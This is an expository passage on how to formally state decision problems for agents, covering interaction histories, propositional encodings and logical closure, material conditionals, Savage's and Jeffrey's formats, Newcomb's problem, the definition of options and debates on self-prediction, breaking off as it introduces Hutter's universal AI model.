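# How to write down a decision problem for an agent in an environment: propositions, variables and logical closure

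## What a formal decision problem has to state

In decision theory, a decision problem is a formal description of a situation in which an agent must choose. It specifies the agent's options, the possible outcomes, the utility of each outcome (a number for how good it is) and how the options relate to the outcomes. The agent may be a person, a firm, a computer program or a thermostat. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment.

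Philosophers, economists, logicians and computer scientists describe decision problems in different formats. Some formats use propositions, which are true or false, some use variables, which take one of several values, and others use causal diagrams or computer programs. The format matters because a procedure for choosing can use only what the description contains, and two formats may include different parts of the same situation.

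The minimum that a decision problem has to state is largely agreed. According to section 12.3, "Sequential Decisions", of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a problem with several decisions in a row has to give the actions available to the agent at each stage, the information it will have when it acts, the effects of the actions and the desirability of those effects. Formats disagree mostly about the effects, specifically what it formally means for an outcome to depend on an action.

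### Inputs, outputs and histories

In the example TANK, a storage tank runs for three time steps. At each step the level is high with probability 0.3 and low otherwise, whatever happened before. A sensor reports the level to the agent without error, and the agent then opens or shuts a valve. Opening the valve costs 10 at either level. Shutting it costs 100 if the level is high and nothing if the level is low. The agent's utility is minus the total cost.

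The sensor reading is the agent's input and the valve position is its output. A history is a sequence of inputs and outputs up to some time. One complete history of TANK is high, open, low, shut, high, shut. Its cost is 10 + 0 + 100 = 110, and its three readings have probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063. Each step allows two inputs and two outputs, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 complete histories.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple, general version of this loop. It starts with a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. An agent is a function that takes any history ending in an observation and returns a probability distribution over actions. An environment takes any history ending in an action and returns a distribution over observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment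 into an agent, so the loop alone does not determine which side is choosing. A decision problem has to specify this by listing options for one side and assigning a utility to what happens.

A policy is a rule that gives an output for every history of inputs the agent might receive. In TANK the agent may have seen one reading (2 possibilities), two readings (4) or three (8), which makes 14 situations in which it must set the valve. With two settings to choose from each time, there are 2^14 = 16,384 deterministic policies (ones that never randomise). A fourth step would raise the number of possible sequences of readings and settings to 256 and the number of deterministic policies to 2^30, more than a billion.

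These counts depend on two conventions. The first is the order of moves. Abel and colleagues let the agent move first and call this choice benign, which is right for an interaction that goes on indefinitely. Over three steps, however, the order changes the counts. An agent that moves first sets the valve once before it has any reading and cannot act on the last reading, so it has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations to provide for and only 128 policies.

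The other convention concerns whether an agent's decisions can depend on its own earlier outputs. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* allows this. In its fire-alarm example, an agent hears whether people are reported leaving a building, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call the fire department. The agent has 4 ways to make the checking decision depend on the report. It has 2^8 ways to make the call depend on the report, on whether it checked and on whether it saw smoke, which gives 1,024 policies in total. Counted this way, TANK has 42 situations and 2^42 policies, over four trillion. Most of the increase is duplication, because many of these policies differ only in what they prescribe after outputs they never produce.

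A policy is a function, in effect a table with fourteen entries, and it doesn't specify how the agent computes them. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian separate the agent function from the agent program that implements it, and point out that a machine may be too slow to implement a given function. A chess program could find the best move in every position by searching to the end, yet lose on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise over the programs that a given machine can run. A decision problem has to specify whether its options are single outputs, programs or, as in some proposals, whole policies.

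A formal decision problem also has to state what utility is defined on. Russell and Subramanian define it on sequences of environment states, whereas *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines it on histories of actions and observations, with later steps discounted so that an endless run has a finite total. In TANK the difference doesn't matter because the sensor never errs. If the sensor misread the level one time in ten, a history containing "low, shut" would not determine whether that step cost 0 or 100, and the description would need a variable for the true level, separate from the reading.

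### From variables to propositions

The output at step 2 is a variable with two possible values. A logical format needs propositions instead, such as "the output at step 2 is open". The same textbook's *5.2 Propositional Constraints* gives the standard conversion. A variable with k values becomes k propositions, one per value. For each pair of them an axiom rules out that both are true, and one further axiom requires that at least one is. A variable with four values thus becomes four propositions and seven axioms. For the valve at step 2 the result is two propositions and two axioms (¬ stands for "not" and ∨ for "or"):

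- ¬open@2 ∨ ¬shut@2
- open@2 ∨ shut@2

The @ notation comes from automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman suggested that a computer could plan by translating the problem into a propositional formula and looking for an assignment of truth values that satisfies it. *Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021) describes this translation, which gives every state variable x a separate copy x@t for each time t. The logic itself has no notion of time, so open@1 and open@2 are logically unrelated unless an axiom connects them.

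The description must also cover what stays the same, which is easy to forget. In Rintanen's formula for an action, a variable is true afterwards if and only if the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false. TANK needs no axiom of this kind because chance sets the level anew at every step, but a tank that stayed full until someone drained it would need one.

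TANK has six variables over three steps, three readings and three valve positions, each with two possible values. This gives twelve propositions, which allow 4,096 combinations of true and false. The axioms require each variable to have exactly one value, which leaves 64 combinations, one for each complete history. Each of these is a world, a way things could be that settles every proposition in the model. A policy is compatible with eight worlds, one for each possible sequence of readings.

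A two-valued variable needs only one proposition and its negation, and some examples below use this shorter form. Giving each value its own proposition is useful if a valve is replaced by one that can also be half open, because "not open" then no longer means "shut". Either form can describe many states with few propositions. The textbook's *1.5 Agent Design Space* notes that thirty propositions are enough to encode 1,073,741,824 states.

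### Background knowledge and its logical closure

The axioms just given belong to the background knowledge K, the set of sentences taken as given when stating the problem. K normally also describes how the sensor works, what things cost and how a predictor behaves. Someone who writes down a few sentences in K is committed to all their consequences. The set of all sentences that follow logically from K is its logical closure, written Cn(K). The textbook's *5.1 Propositions* defines "follows" using models. A model of K is an assignment of truth values that makes every sentence in K true, and a sentence follows from K if it is true in every model of K.

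The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists three conditions on any such operation:

- K ⊆ Cn(K): the closure contains everything in K.
- If K ⊆ L, then Cn(K) ⊆ Cn(L): adding sentences to K never removes a consequence.
- Cn(Cn(K)) = Cn(K): applying the operation a second time adds nothing.

Suppose K consists of three sentences about the first step of TANK.

1. The level is high.
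2. If the level is high, the sensor reads high.
3. If the sensor reads high, the valve is open.

The three sentences together imply that the valve is open, although none of them states it. The three basic propositions have eight possible assignments of truth values. Sentence 1 eliminates the four in which the level is low. Sentence 2 eliminates two of the remaining four, those in which the sensor fails to read high, and sentence 3 eliminates one more. The valve is open in the only assignment left, so "the valve is open" belongs to Cn(K).

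Without sentence 1, four assignments satisfy the other two sentences. Those sentences still imply "if the level is high, the valve is open", but not "the valve is open". Putting sentence 1 back adds consequences and removes none, as the condition on adding sentences requires.

Closure is an idealisation. An agent that believed everything in Cn(K) would be a perfect logician, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the assumption clearly unrealistic. The philosopher Isaac Levi softens it by reading the closed set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. That reading suits a problem statement well, since the author of K is responsible for its consequences, including unwelcome ones. The worst case is a K that contradicts itself. Such a K has no models, so every sentence is vacuously true in all of them and Cn(K) contains the entire language.

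### Conditionals with a false antecedent

Sentences 2 and 3 above are conditionals. In classical logic "if A, then B", written A → B, is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Logicians call this the material conditional. If K implies that A is false, Cn(K) contains every conditional with A as its antecedent, and these conditionals are called vacuously true. For example, the valve is open in every model of K, so Cn(K) contains both "if the valve is not open, the tank is made of gold" and "if the valve is not open, the tank is not made of gold". These two sentences do not contradict each other, and together they are equivalent to "the valve is open".

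There is a decent case for accepting this. The same encyclopedia's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of two balls in a bag, x and y. Someone who knows only that at least one of them is red can conclude that if x is not red, y is. This inference is valid when "if" is read as the material conditional, but not on stronger readings. One can also question whether intuitions about the vacuous cases should count. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) quotes Frank Ramsey, who held that such conditionals "cease to mean anything" once we know the antecedent to be false.

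The philosopher Paul Grice defended vacuous conditionals as true but misleading to assert. In David Lewis's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone points to safe mushrooms and tells a companion, "You won't eat those and live." The companion leaves them alone, so the statement was true.

The problem is harder to dismiss under uncertainty. In TANK, the conditional "if the level is high, the sensor reads low" describes a broken sensor, but read as a material conditional it is true with probability 0.7, because the level is low 70% of the time. An engineer would want to know the conditional probability of a low reading given a high level, which is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the material reading, every conditional with an unlikely antecedent is likely to be true.

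The material conditional works well for stating K, as it does for mathematics. It is poorly suited to comparing options, because an agent that chooses one option makes the antecedents about all the others false, and those conditionals are then true whatever outcomes they state. An agent that can deduce its own output in advance could even base its choice on conditionals that are true only because their antecedents are false. Formats for decision problems therefore tend to connect options with outcomes in some other way, such as a function, a conditional probability or a causal mechanism, and they differ considerably in which one they use.

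### The problem and the rule that solves it

A decision rule is a procedure that takes a decision problem and returns a choice. If the problem is stated separately from the rule, readers can tell whether a disagreement is about the situation or about how to choose in it.

*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in which an agent decides whether to take an umbrella. Leaving it at home has a utility of 100 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, and taking it has a utility of 20 on a dry day and 70 on a wet one. The probability of a dry day is 0.7. (The book's text gives 0.3, but its calculations use 0.7.) Without a forecast, the best action in this problem depends on the decision rule. Maximising expected utility, which weights each utility by its probability, favours leaving the umbrella, by 70 to 35. A cautious rule based only on the worst case favours taking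 it, since 20 is greater than 0.

The problem changes if the agent hears a forecast of sunny, cloudy or rainy before it decides. The decision rule, the weather and the utilities stay the same, but the new input gives the agent eight policies instead of two. Maximising expected utility now means taking the umbrella when the forecast is rainy and leaving it otherwise, for an expected utility of 77.

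This separation is imperfect. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed, while causal decision theory recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The causal rule can't be applied to a problem written in a format that records probabilities but no causal relations, so choosing such a format already settles part of the dispute between the two theories.

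### Newcomb's problem

The second running example, NEWCOMB, is the standard case on which those two theories disagree. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this but cannot see the forecast. Utility is the money received.

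| | Predictor foresaw the opaque box alone | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is an almost degenerate loop of inputs and outputs, with one step, one uninformative input and two outputs, hence two policies. (Abel and colleagues require at least two possible observations, so their definition would need a second one that never occurs.) The example is hard to write down because the forecast is a variable that the agent neither observes nor sets, yet it is correlated with the agent's choice. The predictor is also arguably an agent. The textbook's *1.3 Agents Situated in Environments* treats it as a modelling assumption whether something has purposes or is simply part of nature, and in NEWCOMB the predictor counts as part of the environment.

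In a purely logical format, the predictor is perfect, so K contains the sentence "the predictor foresaw the opaque box alone if and only if the agent takes the opaque box alone". Of the table's four cells, only the $1,000,000 and $1,000 cells are then consistent with K.

In formats that have probabilities, the predictor in NEWCOMB is 99% accurate for each choice separately. Given that the agent takes only the opaque box, the probability that the predictor foresaw this is 0.99, and the same holds given that the agent takes both boxes. An overall success rate of 99% would not be enough, because if 99 in every 100 agents took only the opaque box, a predictor could reach that rate by forecasting that choice for everyone. These conditional probabilities don't assign a probability to the agent's own choice, and they don't specify whether the forecast would have been different had the agent chosen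 otherwise.

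## Acts as functions or acts as propositions: Savage and Jeffrey

The 99% figure in NEWCOMB is the probability of a correct forecast given the agent's choice. A decision problem can contain that number only if probabilities can depend on choices. In Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), whose format is standard in economics, an act is a function and has no probability. In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an act is a proposition, like "it will rain".

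### Savage's states, consequences and acts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the parts of a problem in Savage's format:

- States are features of the world that the agent cannot control and is uncertain about.
- Consequences are the outcomes that matter to the agent.
- An act is a function f that assigns a consequence f(s) to every state s.

The agent has a probability P for the states and a utility u for the consequences. The expected utility of an act is

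U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

In NEWCOMB the natural states are the two possible forecasts, and the consequences are the four sums of money. Each row of the payoff table is then an act. Let p be the probability that the predictor forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box. Taking only that box has an expected utility of 1,000,000p. Taking both has 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which equals 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both dominates taking one, because it is better by $1,000 in each state, and so it has the higher expected utility whatever p is. The calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy, because each state has a single probability that applies to both rows.

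Under the Sure Thing Principle, one of Savage's axioms, a comparison of two acts may ignore any state in which they have the same consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is reasonable only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. A smoker who is deciding whether to quit can't use "I live to 80" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. The states would instead have to describe how the smoker's body reacts to tobacco.

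The forecast in NEWCOMB is not independent of the choice either, but the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" are independent of it. They have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 whichever act the agent chooses.

| | Predictor is right (0.99) | Predictor is wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

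Neither act dominates now. The expected utilities are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so taking one box is the better act by Savage's formula, although the story has not changed.

The two tables correspond to two readings of "cannot control". The agent cannot influence a forecast made yesterday, but whether that forecast turns out right depends partly on what the agent does today. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, takes up David Lewis's proposal that a state is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. NEWCOMB has two such hypotheses, one for each possible content of the opaque box, which gives the first table again. Savage's format has no place to record this reasoning, so whoever draws up the table has to settle the causal question beforehand.

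### Jeffrey's single algebra

Jeffrey's format has only propositions, which are sets of worlds. They form a Boolean algebra, a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". The agent has a probability and a desirability for each of them, whether it describes an act, a state or an outcome. The desirability of a proposition A is

Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ | A),

where the Aᵢ are mutually incompatible and together cover all the ways in which A could be true. The formula is not restricted to acts. As Jeffrey, in the chapter *Decision*, remarks, someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one without being able to affect the weather.

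For NEWCOMB, let ONE and BOTH be the propositions about what the agent takes, and SAW-ONE and SAW-BOTH the propositions about what the predictor foresaw. They combine into four worlds, which generate an algebra of 2^4 = 16 propositions. The acts have these desirabilities:

- Des(ONE) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Des(BOTH) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

A much worse predictor would give the same ranking. If the predictor is right with probability r for either choice, ONE has the higher desirability whenever r is above 0.5005. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, warns against assuming that ordinary similarity between two people is enough to reach even this low threshold. His example is a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. A threshold of 0.5005 corresponds to a correlation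 of 0.001 between the two choices. Tosses of two identical coins in separate rooms have no correlation, and it would take very strong evidence to establish even a correlation of 0.001 between the players' choices.

The values $990,000 and $11,000 come from evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey's format does not require. Schwarz notes that several causal decision theorists also treat acts as propositions. They replace P(Aᵢ | A) with the probability of Aᵢ on the supposition that the agent were to do A. Yesterday's forecast would be the same whichever choice the agent made, so SAW-ONE has the same probability p under both suppositions, and BOTH is again worth $1,000 more. P alone doesn't determine these suppositional probabilities, so the description also needs something like a rule for intervening on variables.

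### What a model of oneself should contain

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, proposes two conditions on a model for an agent that regards itself as part of the world. Richness requires the model to include everything the agent reasons about, including the agent itself. Austerity requires the model to depend only on things that the agent thinks might hold. Both conditions are relative to the agent's beliefs, so the model for an agent that believes in magic may include magic. Herrmann argues that standard decision theory, which keeps acts apart from the things the agent has beliefs about, is not naturalistic in this sense.

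Savage's format violates richness because "I take both boxes" is a function, not a set of states, so the agent can't have a degree of belief in it. The table with "right" and "wrong" as states restores the predictor's accuracy, but the agent still has no opinion about what it will do.

The format violates austerity because Savage's main theorem requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, a requirement philosophers call the Rectangular Field Assumption. With two forecasts and four sums of money, NEWCOMB has 4² = 16 such functions, and the agent can perform only two of them. One of the others pays $1,001,000 if the predictor predicted that the agent would take both boxes and nothing otherwise, although the agent is certain that the opaque box would be empty if the predictor had predicted this. More detailed consequences make the problem worse. Savage also requires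 a consequence to be equally good in every state, so a person who likes lemonade only on hot days needs "lemonade in hot weather" as a consequence. This person must then rank a function that delivers lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

Jeffrey's preference ordering covers only propositions with a probability above zero. If the predictor is perfect, two of the four worlds have probability zero, and removing them shrinks the algebra from sixteen propositions to four. ONE is then worth $1,000,000 and BOTH $1,000. Savage's first table keeps all four cells, and the dominance argument still uses the two that the agent knows to be impossible. Herrmann finds that Jeffrey's framework is almost rich enough but doesn't represent how the agent identifies its options.

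In Savage's favor, however, his theorem starts from preferences alone. If they satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function represents the agent's beliefs about the states. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. The impossible acts help because they supply enough artificial bets to make such comparisons for all events.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem for Jeffrey's format in the 1960s. It relies on two distinctive conditions:

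- Averaging: if two propositions are incompatible, "one or the other" is never better than both or worse than both. In NEWCOMB, "ONE or BOTH" must lie between 11,000 and 990,000, and it lies at 500,500 if the agent thinks the two acts equally likely.
- Impartiality: this is a test for equal probability. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B, and C is better than either, with all three incompatible. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, and replacing C with another such proposition must not change the result.

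Jeffrey wrote of Impartiality that "the axiom is there because we need it". Bolker's theorem also requires that every proposition be divisible into smaller ones, for example by the result of a coin toss. The sixteen propositions of NEWCOMB would therefore be part of a much larger algebra. Even then, the result is weaker than Savage's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Economists who recognise only beliefs that choices reveal consider this a serious defect, but the philosopher James Joyce thinks we should not expect preferences to settle beliefs so completely. For those who want uniqueness, he suggests adding conditions on the agent's comparative beliefs.

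Schwarz gives economists another reason to keep Savage's functions. People have stable preferences between functions that specify what they will get in each state, but not between saying "yes" and saying "no", because their choice of answer depends on whether they are offered a piece of cake or a saucer of mud.

Someone who only wants to write down a decision problem can supply the probabilities directly and needs neither theorem. They can also leave out the fourteen functions that nobody can perform, which removes most of the austerity complaint. The richness complaint remains, because even a two-row table has no proposition about the agent's act.

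### Which propositions are options

For Jeffrey, an agent chooses by deciding to make some proposition true, so the options are propositions the agent can make true. The algebra does not mark which propositions are options. Among the sixteen propositions of NEWCOMB, ONE and BOTH have the same formal status as "the agent takes both boxes or the opaque box is empty".

Lewis (1981) defined an agent's options using a partition of propositions that distinguish worlds in which the agent acts differently. These propositions are the agent's options if it can make any of them true at will but cannot make anything more specific true at will. Schwarz objects in *What are our options?* that this definition lets in facts the agent cannot influence. If I can raise my hand at will, I can also make it true at will that I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This conjunction is more specific, so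 by Lewis's wording "I raise my hand" is not an option.

The same thing happens in NEWCOMB. Suppose the predictor in fact foresaw ONE. The agent makes "ONE and SAW-ONE" true by taking the opaque box alone, and false by taking both. The definition would therefore replace ONE with "ONE and SAW-ONE", worth $1,000,000, and BOTH with "BOTH and SAW-ONE", worth $1,001,000. Taking both boxes would be worth more because the options contained a fact the agent doesn't know.

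Schwarz repairs the definition by requiring that an option not entail any truth that the agent is not certain of and cannot make false. The options are the most specific propositions that meet this requirement and that the agent can make true. The forecast is a fixed fact unknown to the agent, so no option may entail it, and ONE and BOTH qualify as options again.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz finds that the problem goes deeper. An agent comes across a shrub and considers eating a berry, which is in fact a blueberry but might, for all the agent knows, be a poisonous tutsan berry. "I eat a blueberry" is too specific to be an option, because conditional on it the risk of poisoning is close to zero. "I eat something" is too vague, since it doesn't distinguish the berry from a cracker in the agent's bag. Schwarz suggests three conditions for getting the level of detail right:

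- Ability: the agent can make every option true.
- Cover: whatever the agent can make true would come about if it chose some option.
- Maximality: no option entails another.

Decision theory is supposed to advise agents in the light of their own information, so one might also restrict options by what the agent is certain of. It is not enough for the agent to be certain that it can make each option true. An agent facing one berry of each kind, without knowing which is which, may be certain that it can eat the blueberry and still not know how. A stronger condition is that the agent could become certain that the option is true merely by deciding on it. This rules out "I eat the blueberry", but it also rules out nearly everything else, even "I raise my arm", because an agent that decides to raise its arm might turn out to be paralysed.

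This problem is worse in Jeffrey's example of a marksman, who controls his posture so finely that he in effect chooses among thousands of configurations of his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each, but he has no descriptions of these configurations. Treating the options as decisions or attempts doesn't help, because "he decides to shoot at the target" is equally unspecific, and people can be wrong about what they have decided.

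Jeffrey had a second account for such cases, in which an option is an assignment of probabilities to several propositions. A robot's option might be "move left with probability 0.8, stay put with probability 0.2". Schwarz objects that the robot must somehow work out which of these assignments are available. If it learns that the floor is slippery, the probabilities should change, perhaps to 0.5 and 0.5, and the account doesn't explain how.

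His own solution is to add "virtual" propositions to the algebra. For every internal state X that can control the agent's behaviour, he adds a new element X\*, which is only a tag and doesn't describe the movement or the electrical signal that causes it. X\* is logically independent of all ordinary propositions but probabilistically connected with them. For example, the robot may give "I move left" a probability of 0.9 given X\*, and revise this probability when it sees what happens. Choosing X\* makes the robot certain of X\* and of nothing else. This easily satisfies Cover and Maximality, because there can be as many tags as control states, and the tags entail nothing about the world.

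Like the output symbols in the loop of inputs and outputs, the tags have no meaning apart from what the environment does with them. Using them sacrifices some richness. Schwarz concludes that Jeffrey was not quite right to represent choices as ordinary propositions about nature. He also sets aside cases in which something, such as a demon watching its brain, would stop the agent from deciding at all.

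Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, adds that an agent built this way could treat its tags as interventions, with consequences but no represented causes. In his example, Jack can take a bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, so hiring it would be evidence that he is rich, but that is no reason to hire it. An agent that never infers the causes of its own choices will not treat this evidence as a reason. It will also not infer yesterday's forecast from today's choice, so this version of the proposal favours the causal side in NEWCOMB.

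### Probabilities for one's own acts

If ONE and BOTH belong to the algebra, we can ask how probable the agent thinks they are. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that the agent should not assign them probabilities while it is deliberating. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent does not give any of its options probability 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all.

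Levi's position rests on his account of belief, in which the agent's body of full beliefs K is logically closed. He defended this requirement against the philosopher Henry Kyburg, as he recalls in *Deductive closure* (2012). A proposition is a serious possibility for the agent if it is consistent with K. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi describes an agent that fully believes it will carry out exactly one act from a given list. The acts on the list are its options only if each is a serious possibility. Levi prefers this formulation of the weak thesis to one about probability 0, because something can have probability 0 without being impossible. For example, the proportion of heads in an infinite series of fair coin tosses converges to one half with probability 1, but a series in which it fails to converge is still logically possible.

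Spohn's simplest argument for the strong thesis is that the probabilities of acts play no role in decisions. Raising the agent's probability for ONE from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves Des(ONE) at $990,000, because the formula uses only probabilities conditional on the act. The increase does raise the probability of SAW-ONE, from 0.5 to 0.892.

He also argues that no betting behaviour could reveal such a probability. Suppose the evidential agent in NEWCOMB can buy bets on BOTH, and the predictor's accuracy stays at 99%. BOTH is worth $979,000 less than ONE, so the agent will buy a bet and take both boxes only if the bet's net gain is larger than that. It will pay $1,000,000 for a ticket that returns $2,000,000 but refuse to pay $10,000 for one that returns $500,000, even though the first ticket costs half of its prize and the second only a fiftieth. The agent's choice depends on the size of the gain and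 not on the odds, so no betting rate can be identified with a probability. Rabinowicz observes that the argument tacitly assumes an agent certain of its own rationality. That is awkward for Spohn, since such certainty is itself a prediction about what the agent will do.

Levi draws a different conclusion from bets. Applied to NEWCOMB, his argument runs as follows:

1. The agent prefers ONE to BOTH, and someone offers it a bet that pays S if it takes one box.
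2. It can now combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet.
3. At any price below S, the best combination is to accept the bet and take one box. The fair price is therefore S itself, which is a betting rate of 1.
4. If betting rates measure probabilities, the agent is certain that it will take one box.
5. BOTH is then no longer a serious possibility, so it is not an option.

The same reasoning applies to every choice, so an agent that assigns probabilities to its own acts would find that its only options are the acts its decision rule permits, and the rule would never exclude an option. Levi calls this vacuity and takes it as a reason to prohibit such probabilities.

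Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together is not the same as being willing to do one of them. An agent that doubts whether it will take one box should be wary of paying nearly S for a bet that it will. Levi answers that the combination is by hypothesis under the agent's control, which rules out the doubt. He concedes that probabilities for one's acts are not incoherent as long as they play no part in calculating expected values, but says that they are then a "useless epiphenomenon". The remaining dispute is largely about whether a probability must guide bets to count as a probability.

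An agent may have had excellent evidence yesterday that it would probably take one box today. The strong thesis has the odd consequence that the agent must drop this estimate when it begins to deliberate, even though it still remembers the evidence. Rabinowicz suggests, on behalf of Levi and Spohn, that the mind might have separate modules for belief and choice, with the forecast unavailable only to the choice module. The thesis also conflicts with Bolker's theorem, which yields a probability for every proposition in the algebra, including acts. The desirability formula still works without probabilities for acts if conditional probabilities such as P(SAW-ONE | ONE) are taken as basic rather than defined as ratios.

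#### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

Gaifman gives a different argument for the prohibition, based on an analogy to the liar paradox. Adam may take one or both of two boxes that contain $10 each. Mr Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises him $100 more if he acts irrationally. Every choice then undermines Adam's reason for making it. For example, taking one box looks irrational, so it should earn the bonus. But if Adam takes one box to earn the bonus, his choice is rational and he loses the bonus.

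Gaifman's remedy is the acyclicity principle, under which the reasons for choosing an act may refer to the available options but not to the choosing itself. The only exception is for signalling, as when someone goes to the airport so that a friend will know they chose to come. Mr Z's promise refers to the choosing, so Adam must disregard it, and he takes both boxes for $20. An estimate of how likely one is to choose an act also refers to the choosing, so both Levi's and Spohn's theses follow.

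The principle also implies that if the agent judges that its choice has no bearing on some event, the choice and the event must be probabilistically independent, since otherwise the event would provide information about the choice. If the forecast in NEWCOMB is such an event, P(SAW-ONE | ONE) must equal P(SAW-ONE). This would rule out the 99% figures, and Jeffrey's formula would then favour taking both boxes by $1,000. But Gaifman takes one box. He thinks that an agent who has repeatedly seen people take one box and get rich can no longer say that its choice has no bearing on the forecast, even though the forecast lies in the past. The answer in NEWCOMB therefore depends on which events the agent judges its choice to bear on, and the principle leaves that judgement to the agent.

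#### The case for self-prediction

Jeffrey lets the probabilities of acts change during deliberation. No act has a probability near 1 at the start, but one does at the end. This is a decision rather than a discovery because the agent regards changes in the probabilities of its acts as driving the changes in the probabilities of other propositions.

This leads Jeffrey to a test for causal judgements. An agent treats an act as promoting an effect if the effect is more probable given the act than without it, and both conditional probabilities stay constant while the probability of the act varies. Jeffrey contrasts this with a hypothesis of the statistician R. A. Fisher, on which a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop cancer. With Jeffrey's figures, a smoker who is unsure about the gene gives cancer a probability of 0.093 if he continues and 0.025 if he quits. Once he knows whether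 he has the gene, the probability is the same whether he continues or quits, at 0.2 if he has the gene and 0.01 if he doesn't. The conditional probabilities were not constant, so smoking was only a symptom. By the same test, an agent in NEWCOMB whose 99% figures stay constant is treating its choice as promoting the forecast. Many causal decision theorists would reject that description, but the test gives the probabilities of acts a use that Levi and Spohn overlook.

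Jeffrey also suspects that Newcomb problems contain too much information. "The predictor is 99% accurate" can mean that 99% of those who take one box were forecast to do so, or that 99% of forecasts of one box come true. If both hold, and the predictor also recognises 99% of those who take both boxes, the odds of ONE against BOTH must be

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1.

The problem statement would then specify, before any deliberation, that the agent will take one box with probability 0.5. NEWCOMB avoids this by stating the predictor's accuracy only conditional on each choice.

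Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the main arguments for prohibiting agents from assigning probabilities to their own options, including those from agency, vacuity and betting, and suggests several theoretical roles for such probabilities. Herrmann seeks a middle course, on which an agent regards itself as controlling a set of alternatives if their probabilities track their desirability. Self-prediction is then part of what control means. The same condition could also fill the gap he found in Jeffrey's framework, because it would identify the options from within the model.

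### When background knowledge entails the act

The weak thesis has wider support than the strong one, and it matters for anyone who writes down K. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and a reliable witness tells the agent that the forecast was one box. K then contains two sentences:

1. SAW-ONE if and only if ONE.
2. SAW-ONE.

Neither sentence alone settles what the agent does, but ONE belongs to Cn(K). On Levi's account, the agent therefore has only one option and nothing to decide. In Jeffrey's format, P(BOTH) is 0, so P(SAW-ONE | BOTH) is 0 divided by 0. This leaves BOTH with no defined desirability, so it can't be ranked against ONE or any other proposition.

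In Savage's first table, by contrast, the probability p becomes 1 and the expected utilities are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. The formula therefore recommends taking both boxes, even though K rules that out. The table does not show this conflict because acts are not propositions in Savage's format.

Schwarz's tags avoid the entailment only formally. K contains ordinary propositions, so it entails none of the tags, and the agent still has a tag for reaching towards each set of boxes. But an agent that is certain of ONE is also certain of ONE given either tag that has positive probability, so it must expect to end up with one box whichever tag it chooses.

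K can entail the act even without a witness. For example, K entails ONE if it contains the payoffs, the probabilities and the sentence "the agent takes the act with the highest desirability". A similar difficulty arises for agents that can prove facts about their own output. It also arises in game theory, because game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Each player could then deduce that it will not make an irrational move, and that move would no longer be an option. Rabinowicz reports a repair by Frederic Schick, in which each player believes that the others are rational and that they believe the same of everyone else, but needs no belief about its own rationality. The same repair works for a single agent, whose K can describe the predictor, the boxes and the payoffs while leaving out the agent's decision rule.

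## Interaction histories: the model behind universal artificial intelligence

A problem statement that leaves out the agent's decision rule must still connect the agent's outputs to what follows them. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) makes this connection using only conditional probabilities.

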